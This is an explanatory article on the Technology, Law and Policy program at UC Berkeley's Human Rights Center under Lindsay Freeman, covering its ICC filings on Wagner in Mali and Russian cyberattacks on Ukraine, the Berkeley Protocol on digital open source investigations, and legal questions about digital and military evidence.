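# The Technology, Law and Policy Program at UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center under Lindsay Freeman

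## The program, its people and the court it addresses

The Technology, Law and Policy program is part of the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, School of Law. It studies how digital technology changes war and ways of proving war crimes. Its lawyers and investigators look at how governments and armed groups use phones, software and social media to commit atrocities. They also collect digital evidence and build cases from it for the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Lindsay Freeman, a US-qualified lawyer, directed the program until at least mid-2025 and has since left the Center.

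The Center dates from 1994. According to Idealist's *Human Rights Center* listing, it researches war crimes and other serious violations, supports efforts to hold perpetrators to account, and trains students and advocates to document abuses. Outsiders can't easily distinguish the program from the rest of the Center. Freeman herself tended to credit the cases to the Center or to "Berkeley's team."

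### What the program does

The work consists of legal research, policy advice, training and case-building, and Freeman took part in all of it. Case-building is the least usual of these for a university. In *War Crimes for Fun and Profit* (2025), Freeman wrote that the Center was building "potential criminal cases" against the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company (a business that sells fighting or other military services). The cases are "potential" because a university cannot charge anyone with a crime. It can write up the facts and the law as a prosecutor might and send the result to somebody who can bring charges. In October 2024 the team did this for Wagner's conduct in Mali, as it had earlier for Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine.

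Freeman's Just Security article on commercial spyware, *The Rome Statute in the Digital Age*, is a fair example of the legal research. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the ICC and defines its crimes, was finished long before companies sold phone-hacking tools to governments, but Freeman argued that its terms are broad enough to cover their use. One of its crimes against humanity is persecution, which means severely depriving people of fundamental rights because of the group they belong to. Freeman argued that spyware contributes to persecution if a government uses it to locate activists or members of a minority and then detains, tortures or kills them. The treaty also punishes people who aid a crime, so she argued that an executive who keeps supplying and customizing a tool, knowing that the buyer uses it to persecute journalists, might be liable too.

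Her main example was the Chinese region of Xinjiang, where the authorities ran a platform that pooled checkpoint records, phone scans and facial recognition. It flagged people for ordinary acts such as using an encrypted messaging app, and security services used the alerts to choose whom to interrogate or detain. The example shows clearly how software can become part of a crime, but it is less useful for showing what the ICC could do, because China has not joined the court. The precedents Freeman offered for charging suppliers are also limited. They come from French courts, where executives of the surveillance firms Amesys and Nexa face indictments for complicity in torture, while a similar investigation of a third firm, Qosmos, ended without a trial.

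Some of the policy advice was addressed to the court itself. In *How to Prepare the International Criminal Court for Our Digital Future* (October 2021), Freeman and Raquel Vazquez Llorente, who then represented the International Federation for Human Rights at the court, proposed changes to how the ICC handles digital material. They suggested, among other things, that the Prosecutor ask internet companies to preserve user data before an investigation formally opens, because the data may be gone by then. They thought the court could meet many of the coming problems without amending the treaty, by reading existing rules differently and adopting new practices and technology. Freeman also served on the ICC's Technology Advisory Board. At Oxford she worked on a project about technology companies' policies for moderating and preserving users' posts that expose international crimes, according to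 the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict's *Lindsay Freeman*.

Freeman ran the Center's professional workshops in online investigation and developed a course for the Institute for International Criminal Investigations. She had earlier led the drafting of the Berkeley Protocol, the guide to digital open source investigations that the Center published with the UN Human Rights Office in 2020.

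### Names, dates and people

Freeman's first known title at the Center was Senior Legal Researcher. The World Economic Forum's *Lindsay Freeman* profile places her in The Hague in that role, as lead drafter of what became the Berkeley Protocol. By October 2021 she was Law and Policy Director of what the Center then called the Technology and Human Rights Program. By August 2022 she was Director of Technology, Law, and Policy, according to *Alexa Koenig and Lindsay Freeman Biographies* from the research company NSI. It is unclear whether the Center reorganized the work between those two dates or only renamed it.

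Freeman still held the director's title on July 1, 2025, when she and McBrien discussed the Mali case on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (McBrien and Freeman, 2025). She later became the Center's Senior Director of International Accountability, and by July 2026 she was Investigations Director at another organization, InterJust. It is unclear exactly when she left or who leads the program now.

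InterJust, which began in 2022, prepares criminal files, mostly about war crimes in Ukraine, and submits them to national prosecutors, according to the Sigrid Rausing Trust's *InterJust* profile. It uses open source research and legal analysis, as the Berkeley program did, and also collects evidence on the ground. Freeman's move therefore changed who receives her work more than the kind of work she does.

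Most of Freeman's earlier career was in prosecution. She was a law clerk in a US Attorney's unit for economic crime and securities fraud and a trial lawyer at the San Francisco District Attorney's Office. She then consulted for the ICC's Office of the Prosecutor, which investigates crimes and brings charges. She also worked at the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia, the tribunal that tried leaders of the Khmer Rouge, and, according to the CyberPeace Institute, in the technology industry. This background seems to have shaped what the program produced. Human rights groups typically publish reports, but her team wrote a confidential legal filing on Mali with a dossier of evidence attached, as she described in her 2025 conference talk, *The Wagner Group Can't Stop Posting Its Crimes*.

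Alexa Koenig was the Center's executive director in 2022 and later became its co-faculty director. She directed the development of the Berkeley Protocol, while Freeman led the drafting team. Koenig also co-founded the Investigations Lab, according to the Physicians for Human Rights profile *Alexa Koenig, JD, PhD*. Berkeley students learn there to investigate abuses using social media and other online material. Freeman oversaw the Lab's case-building and strategic litigation team, according to the Just Security biography *Lindsay Freeman*. Through that team, the Lab's work contributed to the program's cases.

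Amanda Ghahremani, an international human rights lawyer, is a research fellow at the Center. Interview Her, a directory of women experts, lists her fields as international criminal law, corporate accountability, transitional justice and universal jurisdiction, the principle that lets a country's courts try certain grave crimes wherever they happened. As a consultant, she has led a project applying this principle to atrocities in Iran.

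The Center has done a substantial human rights impact assessment of large language models. Betsy Popken, who was executive director by March 2024, oversaw it, according to a speaker biography from the CITRIS Policy Lab (2024). Nothing in that biography connects the assessment with Freeman's program.

### How the ICC works

The ICC opened in 2002 and has about 125 member states. It tries only individuals, while disputes between states go to the International Court of Justice, also in The Hague. The ICC has issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin, but it could not convict Russia. The cases that the Berkeley team proposed also concern individuals. An Associated Press story that Arab News ran as *A confidential brief to the ICC accuses Russia-linked Wagner of promoting atrocities* (2025) described the Mali filing as a request to investigate individuals connected with Wagner and with the governments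 of Mali and Russia.

A prosecutor has to connect a particular person to the crime, which is much harder than showing that an army or intelligence service was responsible. Under the Rome Statute, a person can be guilty for committing the crime, ordering it, knowingly helping with it, or contributing to a group that shares a criminal purpose. A commander can also be guilty for failing to act when he knew, or should have known, what his subordinates were doing. Much of the program's work on Wagner therefore went into documenting the chain of command.

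The ICC can generally act only if the accused is a citizen of a member state, the crime took place on a member's territory, or the UN Security Council refers the situation to it. A non-member state can also accept the court's jurisdiction over its territory by declaration, as Ukraine did before it joined. Russia is not a member and, as a permanent member of the Security Council, can veto any referral. The ICC's authority over Russian hackers or mercenaries therefore depends on where they did harm.

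The United States, also a non-member, objects strongly to this territorial rule when it exposes Americans to prosecution. But the rule has been in Article 12(2) of the treaty from the beginning, and negotiators discussed it extensively, as Just Security pointed out in 2026 in answer to the US government. The dispute matters in practice to Freeman's team in California because US sanctions generally restrict what Americans may do for people under sanction. Freeman noted that her team sent the Mali filing before the Trump administration imposed sanctions on ICC personnel. In July 2026 the administration went further with a statement about dismantling the court. Tom Dannenbaum of Stanford Law School called the new posture "a dangerous escalation" in Just Security's *What does the Trump Administration Statement on Dismantling the ICC Really Mean?* (2026).

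Even where it has jurisdiction, the ICC takes few cases. It is meant to step in only when national courts are unwilling or unable to act, and cases must also be serious enough to meet its gravity threshold. In her spyware article, Freeman accepted that this threshold and the court's limited resources leave room for only a small number of cases about digital technology. She thought that convicting even one supplier might deter others from dealing with abusive customers, but she offered no evidence for this.

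Freeman's reasons for addressing the ICC have shifted somewhat between articles. Writing about Wagner in June 2025, she stressed that national police rarely have jurisdiction over crimes abroad and that an international court is better placed to deal with a group that works across borders. In the spyware article she was more hopeful about national courts and pointed to the growing number of universal jurisdiction cases. InterJust specializes in bringing cases to national prosecutors.

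### Writing to the Prosecutor

An ICC investigation can start in three ways. A member state or the Security Council can refer a situation to the court, or the Prosecutor can act on his or her own initiative under Article 15 of the Rome Statute. A panel of judges must first give permission if the Prosecutor acts on his or her own initiative. The Prosecutor needs information to do this, and any person or group may send it in a submission called an Article 15 communication.

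Sending the Prosecutor a communication is easy, but the Prosecutor need not act on it. By the end of September 2010 the Office of the Prosecutor had received 8,874 communications and, after a first review, had dismissed 4,002 of them, about 45 percent, as plainly outside the court's jurisdiction. These figures are old, but they give some idea of how many submissions the office handles. The Berkeley team had an advantage over most senders because the ICC already had investigations open in both Ukraine and Mali when the team wrote about them, so the Prosecutor needed no new permission from the judges. The team was asking the Prosecutor to add suspects and kinds of conduct that those investigations might otherwise have left out.

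An Article 15 communication is also a one-sided document. The Prosecutor has a legal duty to investigate incriminating and exonerating facts equally. Outside senders have no such duty, and the Human Rights Center argues for prosecution in its filings. The accusations in them are best read as claims that nobody has yet answered.

As university researchers, the team had to make that case without the power to compel a witness to talk, search a building, seize a phone or demand records from a telephone company. The Prosecutor's position is only somewhat better, since the ICC has no police force and relies on states for access to places and evidence. Freeman and Vazquez Llorente wrote that a lack of state cooperation had hampered past investigations. They saw the internet as a partial solution, because investigators can do some of their work remotely, without a government's consent.

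This is the practical reason the program relies on open source investigation, which relies wholly or partly on publicly available information, such as social media posts and satellite images. Wagner suits this method unusually well. Freeman's team identified more than 150 Telegram channels and accounts linked to the group, and anyone could read most of them. The team also used internal Wagner documents that were public only because someone had leaked them, so its work relied only partly on publicly available information.

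Investigators have far too much public material to sort through. Freeman and Vazquez Llorente warned that an online investigation has no obvious end point, and that processing and storing what it collects can make it more expensive than it first appears. Posts also disappear, and people alter or fabricate them. An investigator who saves a video may have to show a judge years later where it came from and that nobody has changed it since.

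## The Berkeley Protocol and the writing on digital evidence

In 2018, before the program built its cases on digital evidence, Freeman published an article in the *Fordham International Law Journal* on the digital material that international courts had received and their concerns about its authenticity and reliability. A video is authentic if it is what the prosecutor says it is, such as a recording of a certain execution on a certain day, and reliable if a judge can safely draw conclusions from it. An authentic video may still mislead because it leaves out whatever happened before the camera was running.

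The ICC relied heavily on social media videos of shootings when it issued an arrest warrant in 2017 for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of killing 33 people. A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime, whereas a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The videos were never tested at trial, because gunmen killed al-Werfalli in 2021.

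Prosecutors have since brought more elaborate digital material to court. The Intercept's *How 3D Models and Other Technology Could Make it Easier to Convict* (2023) described the ICC trial of Al Hassan, a Malian rebel, as the first test of such tools. A 3D model helps judges who can't visit the scene, but it also gives the defense more to question, because someone chose the images used to build it and may have guessed at what they didn't show. In 2024 the judges convicted Al Hassan on some charges and acquitted him on others, but it isn't clear from the verdict how much the new tools mattered.

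### Making the Protocol

Berkeley responded to these problems with the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a guide from the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center and the UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR), whose drafting Freeman led. An advance version came out in December 2020 and the final version in 2022.

The work began in 2009, when the Center brought lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists to Berkeley to discuss how to document abuses with digital tools. Workshops followed in Italy, England and The Hague, along with more than 150 consultations. Five of the twelve editorial committee members had worked in international prosecutors' offices, and one was then director of investigations for the ICC Prosecutor. People who would have to defend such evidence in court therefore helped decide how investigators should collect it.

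The drafters wanted common standards partly because material is often used by people who didn't gather it. A UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar used open source information alongside first-hand accounts. The Gambia then relied on the mission's reports when it sued Myanmar for genocide at the International Court of Justice. An investigator who saves a post today can't know which court may want it later, or what that court will ask about it.

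The Protocol is non-binding guidance modeled on two earlier UN manuals, the Minnesota Protocol on suspicious deaths and the Istanbul Protocol on torture. ICC judges decide what to admit under the court's own rules, so a video can be admitted even if the person who collected it did not follow the Protocol, and following it does not guarantee admission. An investigator who follows it should at least be able to explain in her testimony what she did and why. It is unclear how often judges have relied on the Protocol itself.

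The Berkeley Protocol defines open source information as anything that a member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorized access. Leaked and hacked documents qualify once they are public, although law or ethics may restrict their use. A video that an investigator gets by messaging a stranger does not qualify, because the investigator solicited it from an individual.

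The Berkeley Protocol recommends no particular software, since tools change quickly. It sets out fourteen principles of professional conduct, method and ethics, some of which are in tension. Investigators should collect only what they need for a stated purpose (data minimization), which protects privacy and keeps the material manageable, but they should also save relevant posts before these disappear (preservation). Similarly, they may use a false online identity for their own safety, but using one to get into a closed group could violate someone's privacy and taint the evidence.

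### One video through the six steps

Suppose an anonymous account posts a 40-second video with a caption saying that a shell has just hit a market. An investigator following the Protocol would take six steps: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis.

The investigator begins her online inquiry with a question, such as who fired the shell. She writes down what she knows, what she is assuming and what she doesn't know. Her search terms should cover all relevant languages and not favor one explanation, so she also looks for posts suggesting that soldiers were using the market or that the other side fired. She records the search engine and the terms that led her to the video, but she need not log every result. If the account looks useful, she adds it to a monitoring list, noting why it is there, who checks it and how often.

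Before saving the video, she makes a preliminary assessment of whether it is relevant and looks reliable, whether it may soon disappear, whether the file is safe to download, and what legal duties she would take on by holding it. Because the video shows bodies, and platforms are especially likely to remove graphic material, she saves it promptly and leaves the harder questions for later. She also notes why she thinks it is relevant and tags it with the place, date and incident.

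During collection she records the web address, the page's source code and a screenshot of the whole page with the date and time. OHCHR and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center consider these three items the minimum for evidence in court, though they acknowledge that standards vary. Ideally she also saves the video file, the comments, the account's profile and any metadata, such as the file's upload time or location. She then records her name, her computer's IP address, the time, and any false identity she used.

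She also needs a hash value, a short string computed from the file. One common method, SHA-256, gives 64 characters for a file of any size, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string. If an expert repeats the calculation five years later and gets the same string, the court can be confident that the file has not changed since the investigator first hashed it.

A matching hash value proves nothing about what happened before the investigator recorded it, including who filmed the market, where they stood, and whether somebody edited the video before posting it. A fabricated video's hash value will also match if nobody has changed the file since. The value may not match that of the file on the witness's phone, because platforms often convert videos when people upload them. The investigator also has to protect her record of the value, since anyone who could replace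 both the file and that record could hide a change.

Preservation means keeping the file usable and accounting for everything that happens to it. The investigator stores the original untouched and works on a copy. For backup, she should keep at least three copies on at least two kinds of storage, with one copy in a different place. Someone should periodically recalculate the hash values of randomly chosen files to check for decay. The investigator also keeps a chain of custody, a record of who has held the evidence, what they did to it, and the dates and times.

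That record starts when she saves the video. Before then, the video may have passed through several private chats, and she may have found only the earliest copy still online. The word "authentic" can cause confusion because archivists use it for a file that has not changed since collection, even if the file is a fake, while a court needs to know whether the video really shows the attack.

She addresses that during verification by examining the source, the file and the content. She checks whether the account's other posts suggest that its owner is in the town, and whether the owner has ties to one side. She also checks the file for any remaining metadata, because platforms often strip it out. She can compare buildings in the video with satellite images to find the location, and use the length of the shadows to estimate the time of day. She then looks for outside support, such as a second video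 from another angle. Recognizing a face is a job for a forensic expert, because untrained people often get it wrong.

In the investigative analysis, she fits the video into the larger case. She might map the strike alongside others from the same week, or ask a weapons specialist what caused the damage. If she finds gaps, she goes back to searching. Even after all six steps, the video may prove only that a shell hit a market. Connecting the strike to the commander who ordered it usually takes other evidence.

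### Cost, missing evidence and AI-generated video

Few small groups could follow the full procedure, which calls for trained staff, secure equipment, separate storage systems, legal advice and psychological support for people who watch violent footage. The Berkeley Protocol allows for differences in resources and discusses free software as an option for groups with little money, but it warns that a free tool may be insecure or lose its developer, and that opposing lawyers may challenge it at trial. A group that can't do everything should probably concentrate on collection, because it can verify a saved video years later but may never recover a deleted one.

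Even a careful online search can badly understate sexual violence, because women in some places have less access to smartphones and survivors may use coded language. The Protocol recommends studying who uses which technology in a region before starting, and consulting experts who know the coded terms. This helps investigators recognize what they are missing, but they may still need to interview people to learn what nobody recorded.

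AI-generated video is a more serious problem. The drafters knew about synthetic media, and the cover of the advance version is a fake satellite image made with AI. But they wrote before convincing fake videos became easy to make. Several of their checks depend on finding mistakes, such as a shadow at the wrong angle or a building that doesn't match the map. Someone who gives an AI system real photographs of a street may now be able to avoid those mistakes.

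Checks that depend less on how the video looks are more useful. Investigators can study the account's history, search for earlier copies, find recordings by unconnected people and, if they can get there, examine the site. The Protocol already included these methods, so its general approach has held up better than some of the visual techniques. Defendants can also exploit the technology by claiming that genuine footage is fake. A good chain of custody only partly rebuts that claim, because it can't show what happened to the footage before investigators collected it.

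Wells (2025), in *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare*, also warned that fake social media posts can distort military intelligence analysis. Intelligence systems now combine social media posts with armies' own data, so an analysis that includes a fake post can look as if it came from independent military sources. An investigator who used that analysis to confirm the post would be relying partly on the post itself.

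### Evidence from drones and military AI

Armies also collect a great deal of data that never appears online. In *Weapons of War, Tools of Justice*, Freeman (2021) considered what military AI would mean for war crimes investigators, continuing an interest in changing military technology from her 2019 article *Law in Conflict*. She expected smarter and better-connected weapons to leave behind far more data and to change investigations fundamentally. She asked whether the extra sensors would help investigators or burden them, and whether intelligent machines would add to the fog of war or reduce it.

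The war in Ukraine has matched her expectation about data. By mid-2023, drone reconnaissance was reportedly identifying 86 percent of Ukraine's targets, according to Wells. A Ukrainian military system called DELTA combines information from drones, satellites, ground sensors and social media, and one part of it catalogs damaged cultural sites. Software can also translate and search material that people would never get through, such as much of what US forces have collected in Afghanistan since 2001, which remains untranslated.

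The best example of a military sensor exposing a deception comes from Mali in 2022. After French troops left a base there, Wagner fighters reburied about a dozen bodies nearby, and social media accounts blamed France for a massacre. French drone footage of the burial disproved the accusation, and Wells argued that the footage might also be evidence of a war crime, outrages upon personal dignity. France, however, had a strong reason to publish footage that cleared its own soldiers.

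Armies often have little reason to share what they collect. They classify most of it, usually have no legal duty to give it to prosecutors, and generally need an ally's permission to pass on what the ally gave them. NATO countries withheld evidence against Slobodan Milošević from the Yugoslavia tribunal while they still hoped he would help bring about a peace settlement. Wells expected new technology to make governments more secretive. AI can draw conclusions from many small pieces of data, so officials can't easily tell which piece would be safe to release. They may also doubt that a court can keep secrets, especially since hackers broke into the ICC's systems in 2023.

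Military evidence that does reach a court may have a poor chain of custody. Soldiers sometimes have only five or ten minutes at a site and are more concerned with staying alive than with labeling evidence. If an AI system processed the data, even its operators may be unable to explain the result, and an enemy may have fed the system false information. Judges might distrust such evidence because it is unfamiliar, or trust it too much because a computer produced it. International courts have already accepted satellite images, and drone footage raises many of the same questions, which gives some reason for optimism.

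The new sensors will probably help investigators who can get the data, but many will not get it. A university team without legal powers would have to wait for a government to publish data or for somebody to leak it. This is a disadvantage because military records can connect a senior commander to a crime, and public posts seldom do. Access seems at least as important as the volume of data that Freeman asked about.

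### Advice for the court and the platforms

The 2021 proposals for the ICC dealt mainly with material that investigators could reach online. Freeman and Vazquez Llorente wanted the Prosecutor to make early requests to internet companies and more use of Article 56 of the Rome Statute, which covers evidence that may be unavailable by the time of trial. They saw no reason to limit the article to witness testimony. The Prosecutor might use it to preserve data about a country that investigators can't enter, for example when the data is stored on a server elsewhere.

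They also recommended automated tools for collecting internet data in bulk during preliminary examinations, the stage before an investigation opens. This departs somewhat from the Protocol, which generally favors selecting items by hand but accepts bulk collection in some cases. Bulk collection makes sense then, because nobody knows which posts will matter and many may soon disappear. But it also captures private information about people with no connection to any crime, so the court would need strict rules on who can see the archive and when to delete it.

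Freeman and Vazquez Llorente also wanted judges to narrowly interpret the Prosecutor's duty to investigate incriminating and exonerating facts equally. Millions of posts may relate to a single incident, and they argued that a broad reading would make the duty impossible to fulfill. They wanted lawyers to tell investigators what was relevant to the case hypothesis. Some limit is necessary, but investigators may miss exonerating material because it doesn't fit the hypothesis. Working with several hypotheses, as the Protocol advises, would reduce that risk but save less time.

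Freeman and Vazquez Llorente also asked the court to update its rules for electronic evidence regularly and to give defense and victims' lawyers good technology too. They thought that guides like the Berkeley Protocol would have little value unless everyone, from first responders to judges, learned to handle digital evidence. According to Wells, the Prosecutor's office launched an evidence management platform in 2022 and an online submission portal in 2023, both with AI features. It is unclear whether the 2021 advice influenced either one, and better tools for the Prosecutor do not by themselves help the defense.

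In *Revolutions in Justice*, Freeman (2025) observed that scholars had written a lot about how international law applies to new technologies, but that very few court cases had tested their views. She attributed the law's slow development largely to a lack of ways to enforce it.

Freeman's project with Oxford and the International Bar Association looked at how platforms remove and preserve evidence of crimes. A video of a killing may be valuable to a prosecutor and also break a platform's rules on violent content. The company can hide the video from the public and still keep a copy, but someone has to ask it to do so before it deletes the file. In the 2021 proposals, Freeman and Vazquez Llorente urged ICC member states to treat sending such requests as part of their duty to support the court, but states can refuse until an investigation opens.

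## The case for treating Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine as war crimes

In late March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Human Rights Center asked the ICC Prosecutor, Karim Khan, to investigate Russian hackers for war crimes. Its Article 15 communication covered two blackouts, in December 2015 and December 2016. The team blamed both on Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence (the GRU). The ICC had never charged anyone over a cyberattack. In March 2023 the Center sent a second communication proposing charges over the blackouts and three other attacks.

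Both filings are confidential, so outsiders know them mainly through Freeman's articles and WIRED, which received a copy of the 2022 filing. WIRED's *The Case for War Crimes Charges Against Russia’s Sandworm Hackers* (2022) reports that the team began with the blackouts partly because security companies and governments had already traced them to Sandworm. Freeman called the case "low-hanging fruit" that the Prosecutor could pursue while slower investigations of killings and deportations continued.

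In 2023 the team added NotPetya, malware that destroyed data on computers around the world. It also added the hack of Viasat's satellite internet network and a third operation against the power grid, presumably the one in April 2022.

| Date | Target | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 23, 2015 | Regional power grid in Ivano-Frankivsk, western Ukraine | Almost 250,000 people lost power for several hours |
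| December 17, 2016 | Substation serving Kyiv | Parts of the city lost power for about an hour |
| June 2017 | Ukrainian organizations, through NotPetya | Malware spread to at least 65 countries and did about $10 billion in damage |
| February 24, 2022 | Viasat's satellite network | Users across Ukraine and Europe lost broadband, and thousands of German wind turbines lost their connections |
| April 2022 | Vinnytsia Oblenergo, a power company in west-central Ukraine | Some of its 770,000 customers lost service, but the full extent is unknown |

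The details of the grid attacks come mostly from Freeman's *Evidence of Russian Cyber Operations Could Bolster New ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024). She also wrote that more than 3 million customers lost power in 2016. That seems too high, because the hackers hit a single substation and WIRED put the total for both blackouts in the hundreds of thousands. The figure of 65 countries for NotPetya comes from Freeman, Ghahremani and Lombardo's *The Gravity of Russia’s Cyberwar against Ukraine* (2023), but *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026) gave more than 100.

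Accounts of the April 2022 attack also differ. Freeman and her coauthors wrote in 2023 that the hackers "took out" a third power grid, as they had in 2015 and 2016. WIRED's *The International Criminal Court Will Now Prosecute Cyberwar Crimes* (2023) more accurately called the operation an attempt. Freeman herself wrote in 2024 that Ukraine's computer emergency team found the malware before it was set to activate and stopped parts of the attack. Officials confirmed some disruption and estimated that up to 2 million people could have lost power had the attack succeeded. It seems to have caused, at most, a small blackout instead of the large one the hackers intended.

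### What prosecutors would have to prove

The 2022 filing proposed charging the hackers with intentionally attacking civilian objects, meaning anything that is not a military target. In 2023 the team also argued that some of the malware was indiscriminate. The hackers' location in Russia would probably not prevent a case. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) treats someone who hacks a hospital across a border as committing the crime in both countries.

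A cyberattack can be a war crime only if it is connected to an armed conflict. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and fighting continued in eastern Ukraine, so it is easy to show that a conflict existed but harder to show that the attacks were connected to it. When US prosecutors indicted six Sandworm officers in October 2020, they charged ordinary crimes such as hacking and wire fraud and did not mention the war. Freeman argued in a 2022 article for the think tank CEPA that the charges missed the true nature of the attacks. She pointed out that the GRU had helped take over Crimea and thought the blackouts served the same military aims.

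Prosecutors do not have to show that the hackers meant to help the war effort, but they must show that the conflict played a substantial part in the crime. Both blackouts were far from the front, which suggests that the targets were civilian but also makes the link to the fighting less obvious.

International humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in war, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary." Most governments and scholars who have addressed whether hacking qualifies judge it by its effects, so they count a hack that kills, injures or causes physical damage as an attack, but not spying.

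States disagree about whether a hack that only stops a system from working counts as an attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Accountability for Cyber War Crimes* (2023), Freeman argued that it should, even if nothing breaks and the system later recovers. She cited Germany, France, Japan and the International Committee of the Red Cross in support. Denmark, Israel and Peru count only operations that cause physical damage, according to Wilmshurst and colleagues.

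Freeman's reading would protect civilians better, since people depend on many systems that a hacker can disable without damaging them. But one of her arguments was that society now uses the word "violence" for psychological, economic and digital harm. That is a weak basis for a criminal conviction, because the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favor of the accused. ICC appeals judges have disagreed widely about the meaning of "attack" even in a case that did not involve computers.

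The blackout cases can probably succeed without settling this dispute. The Prosecutor's office accepts that loss of function is enough if it could lead to death, injury or damage, for example if a winter blackout cut power to a hospital. It has left open only cases where no such harm could follow. Freeman's broader reading matters more for the Viasat attack, in which customers mainly lost internet access, and for many of the computers that NotPetya disabled.

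Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object." Freeman argued that it should be, because otherwise the law would protect paper medical files but not their digital copies. The Prosecutor's office took no position, but it suggested in its draft that data might count as property, and destroying an enemy's property without military necessity is a separate war crime. That charge might suit NotPetya better than the one the Center proposed.

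Prosecutors must then show that the target was civilian. A power grid may supply both homes and army bases, and Freeman acknowledged that lawyers have traditionally treated such "dual-use" objects as military targets, but she thought this was outdated. She argued that an entire grid should not become a target just because it supplies one military building, as an entire city does not become a target just because one soldier hides in it. The Prosecutor's office now partly agrees. In its view, an attack may be indiscriminate if the attacker could have isolated the military part and chose not to.

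The Ivano-Frankivsk grid is an easier case because, according to Freeman, there was no military target nearby. Viasat is much harder because Ukraine's military used the network, and Russia could say it was cutting off enemy communications, an ordinary aim in war, on the day of an invasion. The charge might then depend on whether the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive.

The argument for treating NotPetya as a war crime is that the malware could not distinguish between civilian and military computers. The Prosecutor's draft includes a very similar hypothetical, a destructive worm that spreads across many different systems. The hackers might answer that they meant to hit Ukraine and did not foresee the damage elsewhere. That defense would be difficult if, as US prosecutors alleged, the code was designed to spread automatically and indiscriminately.

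Finally, the Prosecutor would need to tie the attacks to particular people. The US indictment names six officers and covers the blackouts and NotPetya, which gives the case an unusually good start. But it predates the two attacks from 2022, and it is only an accusation, so ICC judges would have to see the evidence behind it. Hackers conceal their identities, and Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* (2026) lists attribution to an individual among the main obstacles to such prosecutions. To charge a GRU commander, prosecutors would need evidence of his orders or of what he knew.

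Someone would also have to arrest the accused, since the ICC does not hold trials in their absence. The United States had already offered up to $10 million for information about the six officers. Freeman thought war crimes charges might help because ICC members must cooperate with the court, and some of them have no extradition treaty with the United States.

### Malware that controls machinery

Power companies use industrial control systems, computers that run physical equipment such as the switches of a grid. Malware that reaches these systems can cut off electricity or wreck machinery, not just destroy files as it might in an office network. Such malware is rare because building it takes a lot of money and skill. In 2023 Freeman and colleagues listed only seven known examples. Researchers attributed six to Russia and the other, Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, to the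 United States and Israel.

The 2016 attack shows why this malware makes the strongest case. The hackers gathered information for months, then used a custom program called Industroyer to shut off power from the substation. They also tried to disable its protective relays, which cut the current before a fault can damage equipment. A 2019 analysis found that they designed this part of the attack to cause physical destruction, and that it failed only because they configured it wrongly.

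Even governments that require physical damage might accept that as an attack. The preparation also helps to prove intent, because writing malware for a particular Ukrainian substation is a deliberate act. The failure wouldn't excuse the hackers. The Prosecutor's office explained in its draft that this war crime is complete once an attack is launched, whether or not it harms anyone. The same reasoning applies to the operation in April 2022. In WIRED's 2022 article, Bobby Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, asked whether it would be a war crime to black out the same area by bombing its substations.

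### Are the attacks serious enough?

The gravity threshold may be the biggest obstacle. Even if a case meets it, the Prosecutor compares its gravity with that of other potential cases when choosing which to pursue. Jennifer Trahan, a law professor, has argued that the threshold will block most charges over cyber operations. Freeman and colleagues accepted this but thought the five attacks they wrote about were exceptions.

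They relied mainly on two earlier cases. In *Abu Garda*, which concerned an attack that killed twelve peacekeepers in Darfur, the judges considered the effect on the millions of people the peacekeepers were there to protect. In *Al Mahdi*, the judges found the destruction of historic mosques and mausoleums in Timbuktu serious enough because of what the buildings meant to the city's people. Freeman and colleagues argued that an attack on a power grid is likewise an attack on every home and hospital that depends on it.

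These cases show that judges count indirect victims and do not require a high death toll, but not that a short blackout is serious enough. People died in Darfur, and the attackers in Timbuktu destroyed irreplaceable buildings, whereas engineers restored Kyiv's electricity in about an hour. The *Al Mahdi* judges said that crimes against property are generally less serious than crimes against people. *Abu Garda* is also a weaker precedent than Freeman and colleagues implied. They attributed the decision to the Appeals Chamber, but it came from pre-trial judges, who then refused to send Abu Garda to trial because there was too little evidence against him.

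The Center's better argument is that judges assess the gravity of a case as a whole. Five attacks in a little over six years look more serious than two blackouts, especially if they were part of a plan. NotPetya strengthens this argument considerably because it did enormous financial damage and disrupted hospitals in Ukraine and the United States. But NotPetya, the most harmful of the five, is not the attack that best fits the legal definition of the crime, and prosecutors would still have to prove each charge separately.

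Cyber cases also compete with cases about killings. John Hultquist of the security company Mandiant supported charging Sandworm but wondered whether it should be a priority while Russia was bombing Ukrainian cities. Freeman wanted the cyber charges in addition to those for conventional war crimes. Her position answers the moral objection better than the practical one, because the Prosecutor's limited staff would have to handle both.

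### The Prosecutor's response

The Prosecutor's office told the Center privately in 2022 that it was considering the recommendations. In August 2023 Khan wrote in *Foreign Policy Analytics* that his office would collect and review evidence of cyberattacks on infrastructure such as hospitals and power systems. His office confirmed to WIRED that hacking could amount to a war crime if the case was grave enough. Neither statement mentioned Russia or Ukraine.

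In March 2024 the ICC issued warrants for two Russian commanders, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov, over attacks on Ukraine's power system. The charges concerned missile strikes between October 2022 and March 2023, not hacking. Freeman argued that evidence of cyberattacks could still help show a wider Russian policy of depriving civilians of power, because hackers had targeted the energy sector during the same campaign. It would be weaker evidence of either commander's intent, unless prosecutors could show that he knew about the hacking or helped coordinate it.

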